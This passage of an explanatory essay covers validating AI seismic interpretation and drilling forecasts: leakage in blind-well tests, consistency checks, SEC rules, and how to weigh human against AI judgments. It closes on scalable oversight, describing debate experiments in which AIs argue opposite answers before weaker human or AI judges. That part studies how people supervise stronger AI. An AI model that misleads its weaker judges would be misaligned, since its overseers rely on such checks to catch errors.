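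Testing a program on wells close to the ones it was trained on can overstate its accuracy. *A Critical Assessment of PINNs and Operator Learning for Geotechnical Engineering* (2025) gives an example with 200 soundings, which are probes that engineers push into the ground, from five sites. A program trained on a random 160 of them was 92 per cent accurate on the other 40. But a test sounding could lie only 20 to 50 metres from a training one, in much the same soil, so the 92 per cent is weak evidence of how accurate the program would be at a sixth site. Training on three sites and testing on the other two would be fairer.

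*Evaluating Near-Perfect Accuracy Claims in Machine-Learning-Based Leak Detection for Two-Phase Pipelines* (2026) cites research on geographical data in which random splits raised a model's AUC by up to 0.16. The AUC is the probability that a model ranks a randomly chosen success above a randomly chosen failure, so random guessing gives 0.5. If the effect is as large for drilling prospects, an AI with an AUC of 0.70 in a random split might score only 0.54 in a new area.

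The result also depends on which wells the company withholds, because one borehole may contain rock that appears in no other. *Expert lithological labels do not improve learning* (2026), a study of marine sediments, dealt with this by withholding a tenth of the boreholes, retraining the model from scratch and repeating the process 30 times. The spread of the 30 scores shows how misleading the score from a single split could be.

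Data preparation is a less obvious way for information from a blind well to leak into a prediction. Seismic recordings miss the slowest changes in impedance with depth, so developers usually fill in that trend from wells. If a supposedly blind well helped to set the trend, the prediction already contains some of that well's data. *A Transferable Pretrained 3D Model for Impedance Inversion with Sparse-Well Prior Conditioning* (2026) describes a stricter test, in which the researchers used one well to set the trend and the scale and kept three others out of both steps. They also did not use those three wells to choose between versions of the model, since a developer who tries 20 versions and keeps the one that best fits a well has in effect trained on it.

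Published results can also leak into a test. An AI may have been trained on company reports that say a prospect became a field, and a human interpreter may remember the result. Seismic data recorded after production began can also reveal a field, because production changes the fluids and pressure in the rock. The safest test uses a well whose result became public after the AI's training ended, and seismic data recorded before the well was drilled.

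Even a properly blind test may be too small to rank methods reliably. In *Latent Variable-Mediated Cross-Learning for Few-Shot Acoustic Impedance Imaging* (2026), researchers trained several methods on three wells and tested them on one. The best method explained 92 per cent of the variation in impedance at that well and a rival explained 90 per cent, but results from one well can't show which would do better at the next.

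*Physical Cross-Modal Masked Autoencoding for Seismic-to-Well Representation Learning* (2026) trained a model on 83 wells and validated it on eight in one survey, then tested it on a second survey that was not used in its initial training. The second test is closer to what an explorer needs. But part of the scoring compared the overall distribution of predicted values with the distribution in the wells, and a model can match that distribution while putting the values at the wrong depths. The correlation between predicted and measured values is more informative, and for one measurement it was 0.74 in the eight validation wells.

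Like all drilling records, blind wells cover only the prospects that experts chose to drill, so they can't show how the AI would do on the ones they rejected.

### Planting the answer

Synthetic images avoid selective labels because the developer knows what is at every point, including places where no company would drill. If an AI misses large faults in a clean synthetic image, it is unlikely to find them in a noisy real one. Success on synthetic images is weaker evidence of how the AI will do on real ones, particularly if the same program made both the training and test images, since fault-marking networks did much worse on synthetic rock from a different program.

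A developer can make a test more realistic by adding simulated features to a real survey, which keeps its noise and imaging errors. The same method can directly test the claim that an AI sees more than people do. Suppose the developer adds 100 faint flat reflections, and the AI finds 60 while interpreters find 35, with the same number of false alarms. The AI is then better at detecting that kind of reflection, but the test doesn't show whether such reflections indicate oil.

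### Changing the image

A developer can also check whether the AI gives consistent answers on altered copies of the same image. For example, if the developer flips an image left to right, the AI should draw the same faults, mirrored. If it draws different faults, at least one of its two answers is wrong, and the developer can tell this without knowing where the faults are. Researchers run similar consistency checks on language models.

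Other changes to the data should change the AI's forecast. If the developer erases the bright reflection at a prospect and the AI still gives the prospect the same high chance of success, the AI is relying on something else, perhaps the distance from known fields. That may be a sensible basis for a forecast, but it isn't evidence that the AI interprets seismic images well.

Adding noise to test data shows how quickly an AI's performance gets worse as noise increases. *Physics-Informed Cross-Learning for Seismic Acoustic Impedance Inversion and Wavelet Extraction* (2025) reports that a network's impedance estimates became clearly less accurate at high noise levels and with fewer training wells. The network also did much better with one of the three simulated sound pulse shapes than with the other two, and real pulses are often more complicated than any of them. A company should therefore repeat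 such tests with the noise and pulses of its own surveys.

A network can easily be consistent without being right. For example, a network that never marks a fault gives the same result for every copy of every image.

### Images with nothing to find

False alarms matter because most places hold no oil. Suppose an AI scans 10,000 places, of which 50 hold producible oil. It flags 40 of those 50, along with 1 per cent of the empty places, or about 100. Fewer than three in ten of its flags are correct. If it flagged only 0.1 per cent of the empty places, four in five of its flags would be correct. A developer can measure the false-alarm rate by running the AI on thousands of synthetic images that contain no oil or gas.

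Real images that certainly show no oil or gas are harder to find. A dry hole may have passed just beside a field, as the early wells near Johan Sverdrup did, or it may have found a little gas, in which case the AI was right to flag something unusual. Dry holes are still useful if the company knows why they were dry. *The Demonstration of a Reliable Technology* (Sidle, 2010) advises oil companies to test a method where they expect it to fail, so that they know what failure looks like, and to keep all the results.

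A related test can expose leakage. Suppose a company has ten seismic slices through each of its drilled prospects. It shuffles the drilling results among the prospects, so the images no longer relate to the outcomes, and retrains the AI. If the AI still predicts the shuffled results better than chance, it must be recognising prospects from slices it saw in training.

*bioLeak* (2026), which describes software for finding leakage, shows why the real signal has to be removed. In simulated data with no signal, a model could beat chance only through leakage that the researchers had added. When they added a real signal, the model beat chance in all 50 runs even without leakage, so a good score no longer showed whether there was a leak. The software also had trouble detecting one kind of leakage when all the test cases came from the same batch. A company that tests on a single survey could have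 the same trouble.

### Could the rock have formed that way?

An interpretation also has to make geological sense. One check is to undo the faults and folds on a computer and compare the lengths of the layers. If one layer then measures 20 kilometres and the layer beneath it 23, the interpretation is wrong somewhere, provided that both originally covered the same ground and no rock has moved into or out of the section.

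Few experts make such checks. In *What makes an expert effective at interpreting seismic images?*, Bond, Lunn and colleagues (2012) studied 184 experts who had interpreted a synthetic image. Just over a third were right. Only 18 had checked whether their interpretation was geometrically possible and could have developed over time, but they were almost three times as likely as the others to be right.

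In *Structural model creation*, Bond, Johnson and Ellis report that 17 of these 18 experts were right. They also describe the experts as more than 40 times as likely to be right as the others, but that figure is a ratio of odds. The experts' odds were 17 to 1, so an odds ratio of 40.5 puts the others' odds at about 0.42. That means about 30 per cent of the others were right, which is still far below the experts' 94 per cent.

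The 184 experts were among the 412 people in the experiment on disagreement, so both results come from the same experiment. Of the other 228, ten showed evidence of thinking about how the structure had formed, and seven of those ten were right.

These figures show a correlation, which could mislead in at least two ways. Inversion happens in two stages, so people who had already worked out the right answer had more reason to sketch those stages. The scoring may also have favored people who sketched, because it relied on explicit evidence and a drawing of a fault's history provides plenty. Someone who had the right idea but drew only a few lines could have been scored as "unclear".

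### A randomised trial

Macrae and colleagues tested whether thinking about the history of the rock causes better interpretations. They recruited 49 experienced geoscientists from four oil companies and asked managers to divide them randomly into two groups of roughly equal experience. The managers didn't know what the trial was about. The participants had up to 35 minutes to interpret the North Sea section from the survey of 444 geoscientists.

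The researchers told the control group only to interpret the whole image, and told the other group to focus on how the geology had evolved and to write a summary of it. They then counted how many of the experts' key features each person had found, as in the survey.

| | Asked about evolution | Control |
|---|---|---|
| People | 25 | 24 |
| Median experience | 14 years | 20.5 years |
| Median time taken | 22.5 minutes | 30 minutes |
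| Average key features found | 4.12 | 2.54 |

The group that had to describe the evolution scored 62 per cent higher (p = 0.002), despite having less experience and taking less time. With so few people, the size of the effect is uncertain, and the 95 per cent confidence interval under the researchers' statistical model runs from roughly 20 to 120 per cent.

Only 14 of the 25 followed the instruction to write about evolution. They averaged 4.71 features, compared with 3.36 for the other 11, but that difference could be due to chance. Macrae and colleagues rightly kept all 25 in the main comparison, because people who follow a difficult instruction may be better interpreters anyway.

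In the control group, 83 per cent said they had considered how the geology evolved, but the researchers found evidence of this in only one person's work. Some of the others may have done it in their heads. Still, a manager will learn very little by merely asking interpreters whether they considered it.

This trial is much better evidence than the correlation, although it measures resemblance to leading experts rather than accuracy. The written summaries may also have made key features easier for the researchers to spot. A geological check can't settle which interpretation is right, since the five experts' interpretations differed and all passed.

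The obvious equivalent for an AI is to require a history of the rock along with the fault map, then test that history on a computer. Asking for an explanation might not improve an AI's interpretation the way it improved people's, but a fault map that no sequence of movements could produce is wrong whether a person or an AI drew it.

### Do the chances still add up?

Companies can check an AI's probabilities for consistency without drilling results. Peel and Brooks, in *What to expect when you are prospecting*, point out that new information should, on average, leave the chance of success unchanged. They compare new information to an ultrasound scan, which can show parents whether to expect a girl but can't make a girl more likely.

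Suppose a company has 100 prospects, each with a 30 per cent chance of holding oil. It applies a test that is positive for 80 per cent of the prospects that hold oil and 20 per cent of those that don't.

| Test result | Hold oil | Dry | Total | New chance of success |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Positive | 24 | 14 | 38 | 63% |
| Negative | 6 | 56 | 62 | 10% |

The average of the new chances is 0.38 × 63 + 0.62 × 10, which is 30 per cent again. This follows from the law of total probability:

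P(success) = P(positive) × P(success given positive) + P(negative) × P(success given negative).

The test is valuable because it lets the company avoid drilling 62 poor prospects. But it doesn't change how much oil is in the ground, so if an AI raises the average chance of finding oil across a company's prospects, that increase needs an explanation.

The average matters here, not how many prospects go up. In the example most go down, as Peel and Brooks expect for typical prospects. But some information is better at ruling prospects out than at confirming them. If a study moves prospects from 35 per cent to either 50 or 10, then 62.5 per cent of them must go up to keep the average at 35. An AI could therefore legitimately raise most of the chances, provided it lowers the rest by enough.

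The average will also move a little by chance. For 100 independent prospects and the test in the table, its standard error is about 2.6 percentage points, so a rise from 30 to 40 per cent would be very hard to explain by chance. With only ten prospects, the standard error is about 8 points, and the same rise would mean little. Estimates for neighbouring prospects may also rise together for a good reason, such as a study showing that their shared source rock has produced oil.

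When a company compares the average chance of success before and after further study, it has to include the prospects it drops. Peel and Brooks describe ten prospects that each start with a 25 per cent chance of success. After further study, four have chances above 20 per cent and six have fallen below 15 per cent. The average for all ten is still 25 per cent, but if the company discards the six, the remaining four average about 50 per cent. An AI developer who showed only those four would seem to have doubled the chance of success.

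One good reason for an AI to raise the average is that the old forecasts were too low, as they were in Mexico. A company should therefore correct its forecasts for past bias before it applies the consistency test.

Peel and Brooks warn that if the chances rise year after year across many prospects, the cause may be "nongeological influences". For instance, a manager might have set a team the target of raising a prospect's chance from 20 to 30 per cent. Peel and Brooks had no real dataset that tracked such changes, so their evidence is the mathematics and a simulated prospect. An AI could also pass the test without any information about the prospects, by randomly raising half the chances and lowering the other half.

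### When US regulators accept an indirect method

The US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates what companies tell investors, has had to decide when an oil company may rely on a method that doesn't observe the oil directly. Its rules cover reserves, the oil and gas a company expects to recover from known accumulations. Proved reserves are the most certain category.

The SEC's older rules generally required production or a flow test to prove reserves. According to the Federal Register (2009), the SEC widened them because technology was improving, and a company may now use any "reliable technology". The definition in eCFR's *Financial accounting and reporting for oil and gas producing activities* includes computational methods, so an AI could qualify. The company must have tested the method in the field and shown that it gives reasonably certain results "with consistency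 and repeatability" in the same rock formation or a closely similar one. If the company states its estimate as a probability, reasonable certainty means at least a 90 per cent chance of recovering that amount or more.

Suppose a well finds oil down to 2,000 metres but doesn't reach the water below it, and a flat reflection suggests that the oil continues to 2,050 metres. The company can normally count proved reserves only down to 2,000 metres. To include the other 50 metres, it must show that its method of reading such reflections is reliable in that kind of rock. Good results in another basin aren't enough unless the geology matches.

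The SEC considered a stricter definition, under which a method had to be right at least 90 per cent of the time. It dropped that requirement after companies and others objected that the figure would be hard to verify. The objection was reasonable, because even a method that had never failed would need 29 successes in a row before anyone could say with 95 per cent confidence that its success rate was above 90 per cent. The SEC also dropped a requirement that the method be widely accepted, because it would have excluded technology that companies develop privately.

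Under SEC guidance (2013), there is no list of approved technologies. Each company must establish and document that its method works, and give SEC staff the evidence if they ask. Investors see only a short summary, so they can't check the method themselves.

The amount of evidence a company needs depends on what it wants to claim. Sidle suggests that 100 past cases might justify reserves at 20 undrilled locations, but five cases might not. In *Satisfying the Requirement for Establishing Reliable Technology*, Smith, Sidle and O'Connor (2015) discuss a company whose method had led to 20 economic successes in 23 attempts. The success rate was 87 per cent, with a 95 per cent confidence interval of about 66 to 97 per cent. They advise companies to identify how a method could fail and then show that it doesn't, which is more demanding than showing how it could work.

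Even a reliable technology can't establish reserves in an undrilled prospect. The SEC's guidance rules out reserves of any category in a separate block of rock until a well has entered it, and Smith and colleagues conclude that drilling is the reliable technology for a discovery. Mukluk shows why that is reasonable. An AI could have mapped the trap the same way every time, and the map could have made perfect geological sense, but the well would still have found water.

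## What should happen when the AI and the interpreter disagree?

Suppose an interpreter gives a prospect a 20 per cent chance of success and an AI gives it 60 per cent, and both forecasts have passed every check that can be done without a well. The company still has to decide whether to drill. It has five options.

| Response | Chance of success | Right when |
|---|---|---|
| Defer to the interpreter | 20% | The interpreter has information the AI lacked, or nobody has tested the AI on this kind of rock |
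| Defer to the AI | 60% | The AI has the better record on similar prospects and had the same information |
| Average the two | 40% | Their records are about equally good and they tend to make different mistakes |
| Weight them by reliability | Depends on the weights | Both have records long enough to measure |
| Gather more evidence | Open | The answer could change the decision and is worth its cost |

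The company should first work out whether the disagreement affects the decision to drill. If the well costs 40 million dollars and a discovery is worth 150 million before that cost, drilling pays on average when the chance of success is above 40/150, or 27 per cent. Drilling would lose an average of 10 million dollars if the interpreter's estimate of 20 per cent is right, and gain an average of 50 million if the AI's estimate of 60 per cent is right. If the estimates were 40 and 60 per cent instead, the company would drill either way and wouldn't need to settle the disagreement first.

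In this case it may be worth paying for more evidence. If managers think the interpreter and the AI are equally likely to be right, their own estimate is 40 per cent, and drilling now would gain 20 million dollars on average. A study that revealed which forecast was right would let the company drill half the time, for an average gain of 50 million, and drop the prospect the other half. The overall average would then be 25 million, 5 million more than from drilling now, so the study is worth up to 5 million dollars. It is worth less if it might not show which forecast is right.

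### When averaging makes things worse

Averaging the interpreter's and the AI's estimates can be less accurate than using the better forecaster's alone. Suppose both estimate the depth of a reservoir. Each is right on average, but the interpreter's errors have a standard deviation of 40 metres and the AI's 20 metres. If the errors are independent, the average has a standard deviation of √(40² + 20²)/2, or about 22 metres, slightly worse than the AI's. Under these conditions, a simple average beats the better forecaster only if the other's typical error is less than √3, or about 1.7, times as large.

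Weighting by reliability does better. If the interpreter's and the AI's errors are uncorrelated, the best weights are proportional to 1 divided by the square of each standard deviation. The AI then gets four-fifths of the weight, and the combined error falls to 18 metres. But with a correlation of 0.5 between their errors, the best weight for this interpreter is zero. An AI trained on interpreters' labels could easily share their errors to that extent.

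*When Can Human-AI Teams Outperform Individuals?* (2026) includes in its theory of teams one term for shared errors and another for how well confidence tracks accuracy. The second matters because a company may have only the forecasters' stated confidence to decide how much weight to give each forecast. A network's "90 per cent" and an interpreter's "fairly sure" are poor guides until someone has compared their past confidence with results, which can take hundreds of wells for drilling forecasts.

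### ExxonMobil's rule for conflicting evidence

ExxonMobil has a procedure for a similar disagreement, in which a prospect's geology and its direct hydrocarbon indicators (DHIs) conflict. As Monigle and colleagues describe, geologists first estimate the chance of success from nine geological conditions, starting from worldwide success rates for each. They may not count a DHI as evidence that, for instance, the source rock produced oil, because the company would then use the same evidence twice.

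Next, before rating the DHI, the assessors rate its "discernibility", meaning whether oil should be visible here. They consider whether oil in this rock, at this depth and in a trap of this shape, should look different from water. They also consider whether the seismic data and their knowledge of the rock are good enough to show the difference. The weaker of these two factors limits the rating. In most carbonate rocks, such as limestone, oil barely changes the image, and the company advises against DHI analysis.

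The discernibility rating then guides how far the DHI score may move the geological estimate. The calculation uses odds, which are the chance of success divided by the chance of failure:

new odds = old odds × L.

L is the likelihood ratio. It is the probability of seeing this evidence if the prospect holds oil, divided by the probability of seeing it if the prospect is dry. An L of 1 leaves the estimate unchanged. Some invented figures show why discernibility matters:

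| | Oil prospects with a DHI | Dry prospects with a DHI | L if there is a DHI | L if there is none |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Oil should be visible | 92% | 22% | 4.2 | 0.10 |
| Oil would hardly show | 15% | 10% | 1.5 | 0.94 |

A missing direct hydrocarbon indicator (DHI) cuts the odds of oil to a tenth where oil should be visible in the seismic data, but barely changes them where oil would hardly show.

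ExxonMobil has published four anonymous examples with the chances before and after the DHI evidence, so we can calculate L for each. For Prospect A, the odds rose from 0.58/0.42, or 1.38, to 0.85/0.15, or 5.67, so L is 5.67/1.38, or 4.1.

| Prospect | Geology alone | DHI score | Discernibility | Combined chance | L | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 58% | 80% | Moderate | 85% | 4.1 | Success |
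| B | 46% | 5% | Moderate | 8% | 0.10 | Dry |
| C | 72% | 30% | Low | 72% | 1 | Success |
| D | 36% | 45% | Low | 46% | 1.5 | Dry |

Prospect A finished above both of its starting numbers because two separate lines of evidence favoured it. Averaging those numbers would have given 69 per cent. At Prospect B, nearby discoveries made the geology look promising, but any oil should have been visible, and none was. ExxonMobil drilled it anyway, partly to test its understanding of the area, and found 41 metres of good sand full of water.

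At Prospect C, the assessors expected a patchy reservoir with little sand, where oil might not show on seismic data, so they ignored the poor DHI score. The well found oil or gas in a column more than 300 metres high. Prospect D had some good indicators in a structurally complicated place. The assessors raised its chance of success slightly because of them, but the well was dry.

For these four prospects, the combined forecasts have a Brier score of 0.08, compared with 0.15 for geology alone, 0.18 for the DHI scores alone and 0.14 for a simple average of the two. But ExxonMobil chose the examples to explain its rule, so they aren't a fair test of it.

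Prospects C and D also show how people could abuse the rule. Both had low discernibility, yet the assessors ignored the discouraging score and counted the encouraging one. That can be correct, as the second row of the invented table shows, but a team that wants to drill could dismiss every bad score by deciding afterwards that oil wouldn't have been visible. Rating discernibility first makes this harder but doesn't prevent it, because the limits are only guidelines and the assessors choose the final number after seeing both estimates. If they favoured encouraging scores, the average chance across all the company's prospects would gradually rise, which Peel and Brooks's consistency test could detect.

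### How much did the rule help?

Monigle and colleagues report a Brier score of 0.15 for the combined forecasts, against about 0.23 for geology and DHIs used separately. Discrimination rose from about 15 to 30 percentage points. (They call this an improvement of about 50 per cent, but it is a doubling.)

The comparison gives a sample of 50 from the area off Guyana and Suriname. The 30 points may not refer only to those wells, since Monigle and colleagues also report discrimination above 40 points for that area alone. Many of the cases were past wells. The company first calibrated the rule on about 40 combinations of reservoir and seal, which it made anonymous and assessed using only what people knew before drilling. It has drilled about 20 more reservoirs since. Those 20 are the better test, though a small one, because the company couldn't have adjusted the rule to fit them.

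The rule would at least have made ExxonMobil address a disagreement it had ignored. Before drilling Liza, the company had a geological chance of 22 per cent and a DHI score of 40 per cent. It considered the two close enough that it made no adjustment and used 22 per cent. The new rule gives 38 per cent, with an L of 2.2, even though the assessors rated discernibility as low.

A company could use the same approach with an AI. Before seeing the AI's forecast, the interpreter would rate whether the AI should be able to make it reliably, by asking whether anyone has tested the AI on blind wells in this kind of rock and whether the image is as clear as the ones in those tests. A poor answer to either question would limit how far the interpreter could raise or lower their own forecast in response to the AI's.

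The rule against counting evidence twice matters just as much. Suppose a prospect starts with a 30 per cent chance of success, and the interpreter finds a bright reflection with a likelihood ratio (L) of 3, which raises the chance to 56 per cent. If an AI then reports independent evidence that also has an L of 3, the chance rises to 79 per cent. But if the AI is responding to the same reflection, the chance should stay at 56 per cent.

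### Do people and AI make good teams?

Usually, an expert sees the AI's answer and then makes the final decision. Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2024), in *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?*, pooled 106 experiments on such human-AI teams, published between 2020 and 2023. They measured differences with Hedges' g, which is roughly the gap between two averages divided by the standard deviation. On average, teams did better than people alone (g = 0.64) but worse than either people alone or AI alone, whichever was better (g = −0.23).

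The result depended on who was better to begin with. When people outperformed the AI, the team beat both (g = 0.46). When the AI outperformed people, the team did worse than the AI (g = −0.54). One of the experiments used the same AI accuracy for two tasks:

| Task | People alone | AI alone | Together |
|---|---|---|---|
| Identifying birds | 81% | 73% | 90% |
| Spotting fake hotel reviews | 55% | 73% | 69% |

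Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are good at a task are also good at judging when to trust the AI.

Newer AI has not changed the overall pattern. In *AutoAnalysis* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2026), the same researchers used AI agents to find and analyse experiments with generative AI, and collected 1,955 results from 420 papers. Teams again beat people alone (g = 0.53). In the 171 comparisons that also tested the AI alone, teams again did worse than the better of the person and the AI working alone (g = −0.35). Part of that shortfall may be due to the optimizer's curse again. Experiments measure people and AI with some error, so the higher of their two scores, which the team is compared against, tends to be an overestimate.

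Teams of people and AI did better in experiments where each handled different parts of the task. This is only a correlation, but dividing the work suits seismic interpretation, where an AI could trace the layers and faults while the interpreter works out how the rock formed.

Going by these results, giving the interpreter the final say on a drilling forecast is probably right if the interpreter forecasts better than the AI. If the AI forecasts better, letting the interpreter overrule it will probably lose some of the AI's extra accuracy. The choice is difficult because the company may not have enough wells to know which of them is better.

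### Following bad advice and ignoring good advice

People often can't tell when an AI is wrong. In an experiment reported in *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks* (2026), people who saw the AI's two leading answers adopted its suggestion 77 per cent of the time when the suggestion was right and 61 per cent of the time when it was wrong. Seeing the answers raised people's accuracy by 17 percentage points on questions the AI got right and made no clear difference on the others.

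An explanation can make a wrong answer more persuasive. *Human-AI Complementarity* (2025) compared raters who had various kinds of AI help with raters who had none. When the AI was wrong, showing its judgment along with its evidence and reasoning cut the odds of a correct rating by more than half. Raters whose AI help did not include its judgment were not significantly worse than those without help. Interpreters might therefore do better if they saw which reflections the AI relied on before seeing its forecast. Explanations may still help on balance when the AI is usually right, and in *AutoAnalysis*, people gained more from AI that gave explanations.

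Experts can also give an AI too little weight, as 227 radiologists examining chest X-rays did in an experiment by Agarwal and colleagues, cited in *Human-AI Collaboration in Radiology* (2026). According to *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* (2026), the radiologists also treated the AI's signal as if it were independent of their own, which is the double counting that ExxonMobil's rule forbids. Practice doesn't necessarily fix such habits. In the hospital data analysed in *Human-AI Collaboration in Radiology*, radiologists who had used the AI for years still differed widely in how often they disagreed with it.

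How a company displays an interpretation seems to matter less, at least without AI. Alcalde, Bond and Randle (2017), in *Framing bias*, showed seismic interpretations to 761 students, academics and professionals online and asked them to rate their confidence in each from 1 to 10. They varied the presentation in eight ways, such as thick or thin lines and hand-drawn or digital ones, and tried each on two images. Only replacing the seismic data behind the interpretation with a blank background had a clear effect on both images. It lowered average confidence from 5.8 to 5.4 on one and from 6.2 to 5.3 on the other.

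Adding question marks to show doubt did not significantly change participants' confidence, and 21 participants praised the marks. So marking uncertain faults probably carries little risk for an AI developer. But the experiment measured confidence, not accuracy, and many participants had little or no experience interpreting seismic data. People might also react differently if they knew an AI had drawn the lines.

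### Why the interpreter should commit first

If the interpreter records a forecast before seeing the AI's, the company can later compare both with the well results. A forecast made after seeing the AI's may reflect its influence, which the company can't separate from the interpreter's own judgment, so agreement between the two is weak evidence that either is right.

A first forecast also lets the company measure how much the interpreter relies on the AI. With I for the interpreter's first estimate, A for the AI's and F for the final one, the weight given to the advice is

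W = (F − I) / (A − I).

An interpreter who moves from 20 to 40 per cent after seeing the AI's estimate of 60 per cent has given that estimate a weight of 0.5. That is about right if the AI is as reliable as the interpreter and their errors are independent. People typically give advice a weight of about 0.3, according to research cited in *Stuck on Suggestions* (Rosbach, Ammeling and colleagues, 2026).

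Their own experiment resembles seismic interpretation because in both, experts estimate a quantity from an ambiguous image. Twenty-eight pathology experts estimated the percentage of tumour cells in 20 images, first alone and then, two weeks later, with an AI's estimate. The AI improved their accuracy overall, and its estimate influenced their final answer nearly as much as their own first estimate. But in about 7 per cent of cases, an expert who had been right alone switched to a wrong answer because of the AI. The experts gave the AI more weight under time pressure, and those with more professional experience relied on it less.

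Rosbach and colleagues treat the AI's influence as anchoring, but sensible use of good advice would look much the same. The clearest sign of a problem is people switching from right answers to wrong ones.

No published experiment appears to have tested whether seismic interpreters anchor on an AI's fault picks, but they do anchor on their own first ideas. Alcalde and colleagues, who ran an experiment with 161 students, describe the geological concepts people start with as "powerful anchors". An AI's fault map could easily supply such a concept.

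There is weaker evidence that committing to an answer before seeing the AI's improves the final answer. *From Tool to Teammate* (Everett, Bunning and colleagues, 2025) randomly assigned 70 doctors to see an AI's diagnosis either before or after forming their own. Those who saw it before scored 85 per cent and those who saw it after scored 82, a difference that could be due to chance. The first group did significantly better on the final diagnosis and next steps. The AI alone scored about as well as either group, so following it closely was a good strategy on these cases.

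The trial also showed that the AI needs to reach its answer independently. Doctors who went first pasted their answers into the system along with the case. The AI had instructions to analyse the case before considering those answers, but in 48 per cent of a sample of these cases, its list included all three of the doctor's diagnoses, compared with 3 per cent when the AI went first. A company should therefore keep the interpreter's forecast out of the AI's input.

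Interpreters need time to record their own interpretation before seeing the AI's, and *Artificial Intelligence for Subsurface Imaging Understanding* predicts that the industry will instead have the AI interpret the whole survey first and people correct it where it is least certain. That is reasonable for thousands of small faults, which nobody has time to draw twice. The company could still ask interpreters to draw a random sample of slices without the AI, and to record their own forecast before seeing the AI's whenever the forecast could lead to a well.

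### When a panel overrules the AI

A company might ask a panel of senior interpreters to settle disagreements. Breast screening is a cautionary example, because researchers can learn years later whether the panel was right. *Impact of using artificial intelligence as a second reader in breast screening* (Warren, Venton and colleagues, 2026) used past scans from 45,602 women at two London centres to compare the usual two human readers with one human reader and an AI. Pairs of readers then settled the disagreements, and at one centre they also reviewed cases where both readings had flagged the woman for more tests.

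The study included 136 interval cancers, which come to light between screenings.

| Interval cancers flagged | Before the panel | After the panel |
|---|---|---|
| Two human readers | 21 | 8 |
| One human reader and the AI | 44 | 12 |

The first stage flagged twice as many of these cancers with the AI, but the panels rejected most of them. Across all cancer types, the panels overruled the AI in 93 cases where it had correctly flagged the woman.

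The panels had good reasons to be sceptical. They also cancelled about 3,900 needless recalls in the AI group. Warren and colleagues knew the cancer's location in 84 of the overruled cases. The AI had marked the wrong place in 36 of these and only the cancer in 24.

A panel of interpreters could reject most of an AI's false alarms, but also most of the discoveries that would have made it valuable. The panel members have the same training as the interpreter who disagreed with the AI and are looking at the same image, so consulting them is closer to deferring to the experts than to gathering more evidence. New evidence would be a better recording of the same rock, or a test of whether the AI has been right about similar features at blind wells.

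A panel can at least require less evidence to follow up cases that only the AI flags. *Prospective evaluation of artificial intelligence integration into breast cancer screening* describes a programme that kept the AI's opinion from the human readers until they had decided. If they cleared a woman the AI had flagged, two or three senior readers looked again at the places it had marked and were told to recall her for further examination even if the changes were subtle. That examination costs far less than a well, so the equivalent for an oil company would be to approve more study of a prospect on weaker evidence than it would require for drilling.

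### Who owns the number?

Many oil companies already have a procedure for handling disagreements between an assurance team and the people who proposed a prospect. In *Recommended practices in exploration assurance*, Marc Bond, Citron and Weaver recommend that the assurance team have dedicated members and report directly to the head of exploration. Teams that belong to a regional office can come under pressure from local managers who want their prospects drilled.

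The assurance team should send written feedback, ideally within a week, with any changes it recommends to the volumes and probabilities. The written record matters because a well may not test the forecast for years. After drilling, the team compares the forecast with the result and recommends changes to the company's methods.

If the assurance team still disagrees with the people who made the estimates, the estimators' numbers usually stand, and the person deciding whether to drill sees a record of the dissent. At a few companies, the assurance team produces the final numbers instead and answers for them. Bond, Citron and Weaver don't compare the accuracy of the two arrangements.

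An AI reviewer would fit the usual rule. The interpreter's forecast would stand, the manager would also see the AI's, and the company would keep both. The company could use this record to test the AI, and would learn most about which forecaster is better from the wells where the two disagreed. The AI would be independent only if its developer had not trained it to reproduce the same team's estimates.

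Under the usual rule, an AI author's forecast would stand even if human reviewers objected, and no person would have to explain a bad forecast. The less common arrangement suits an AI author better, because an assurance team takes the AI's forecast as evidence and is responsible for the final number. Either way, the company should record the AI's original forecast, the person's original forecast, the final number and the reason for any change. It should also record which version of the AI it used, since it may change versions several times before the well is drilled.

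Responsibility for the decision can distort it too. An interpreter who overrules the AI and gets a dry hole may take more blame than one who followed it and got the same result. If so, interpreters will learn to follow the AI even when they disagree with it. Scoring them on the forecast they made before seeing the AI's would weaken that incentive.

### Using disagreement to choose what to label

Disagreement can also show where an expert's time would help an AI most. *Effective Data Selection for Seismic Interpretation through Disagreement* (Benkert, Prabhushankar and AlRegib, 2024) presents ATLAS, a method for choosing which seismic slices an interpreter should label next. It starts by training a network on two randomly chosen labelled slices, then adds two more in each round.

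After each round, ATLAS compares the new network's rock types with the previous round's, pixel by pixel, and keeps only the pixels that changed. A standard selection method then uses those pixels to pick the two slices the network is least certain about. Without this filtering, large areas of simple rock can hide the few difficult places in a slice.

Benkert and colleagues tested ATLAS on F3, the Dutch survey, and on Parihaka, a survey off New Zealand. They measured the overlap between the network's predicted rock types and the interpreters' labels, and averaged the score over all rounds. With one selection method, ATLAS raised the score on Parihaka from 0.40 to 0.52. The largest gain on F3 was about 0.04. These gains show only that the network learned the interpreters' labels faster.

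ATLAS compares successive versions of one network rather than different interpreters, so it can't find a mistake that both versions make. Benkert and colleagues noticed that in early rounds, networks consistently misidentified rare structures. Because the answers there didn't change, ATLAS tended not to select them. A company that reviews only the places where its AI and its interpreters disagree would likewise miss the mistakes they share, so it should also review a random sample of the places where they agree.

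## What does this teach about supervising AI that outperforms its supervisors?

Researchers test scalable oversight methods mostly on questions they already know the answers to, much as an oil company tests an AI on wells it has already drilled. This makes the tests quick to score, but the methods will matter most on questions nobody can answer yet.

### Two AIs argue and a weaker judge decides

In debate, which Irving and colleagues proposed in 2018, two equally capable AIs defend opposite answers to a question, and a person or a weaker AI judges between them. If a false answer is harder to defend than a true one, the judge can pick the right answer without being able to work it out alone. Researchers often compare debate with consultancy, in which a single AI argues unopposed for one answer, right or wrong.

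Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026), in *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, tested both on 507 people in five experiments. They wrote 100 pairs of statements, one true and one false, about ten scientific and technological developments that few people know well. Claude Opus 4.5 argued both sides, in three turns of up to 100 words each. Each person chose the statement they thought was true, read a debate about it and chose again. By design, about half the judges started with a mistaken belief about the topic.

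| Judge and method | Right before | Right after |
|---|---|---|
| People, debate | 41.3% | 57.6% |
| People, consultancy | 51.3% | 48.8% |
| People, debate and a weighted vote | 45.8% | 65.3% |
| GPT-5.2, debate | 84.9% | 90.4% |
| Claude Sonnet 4, debate | 85.3% | 79.0% |

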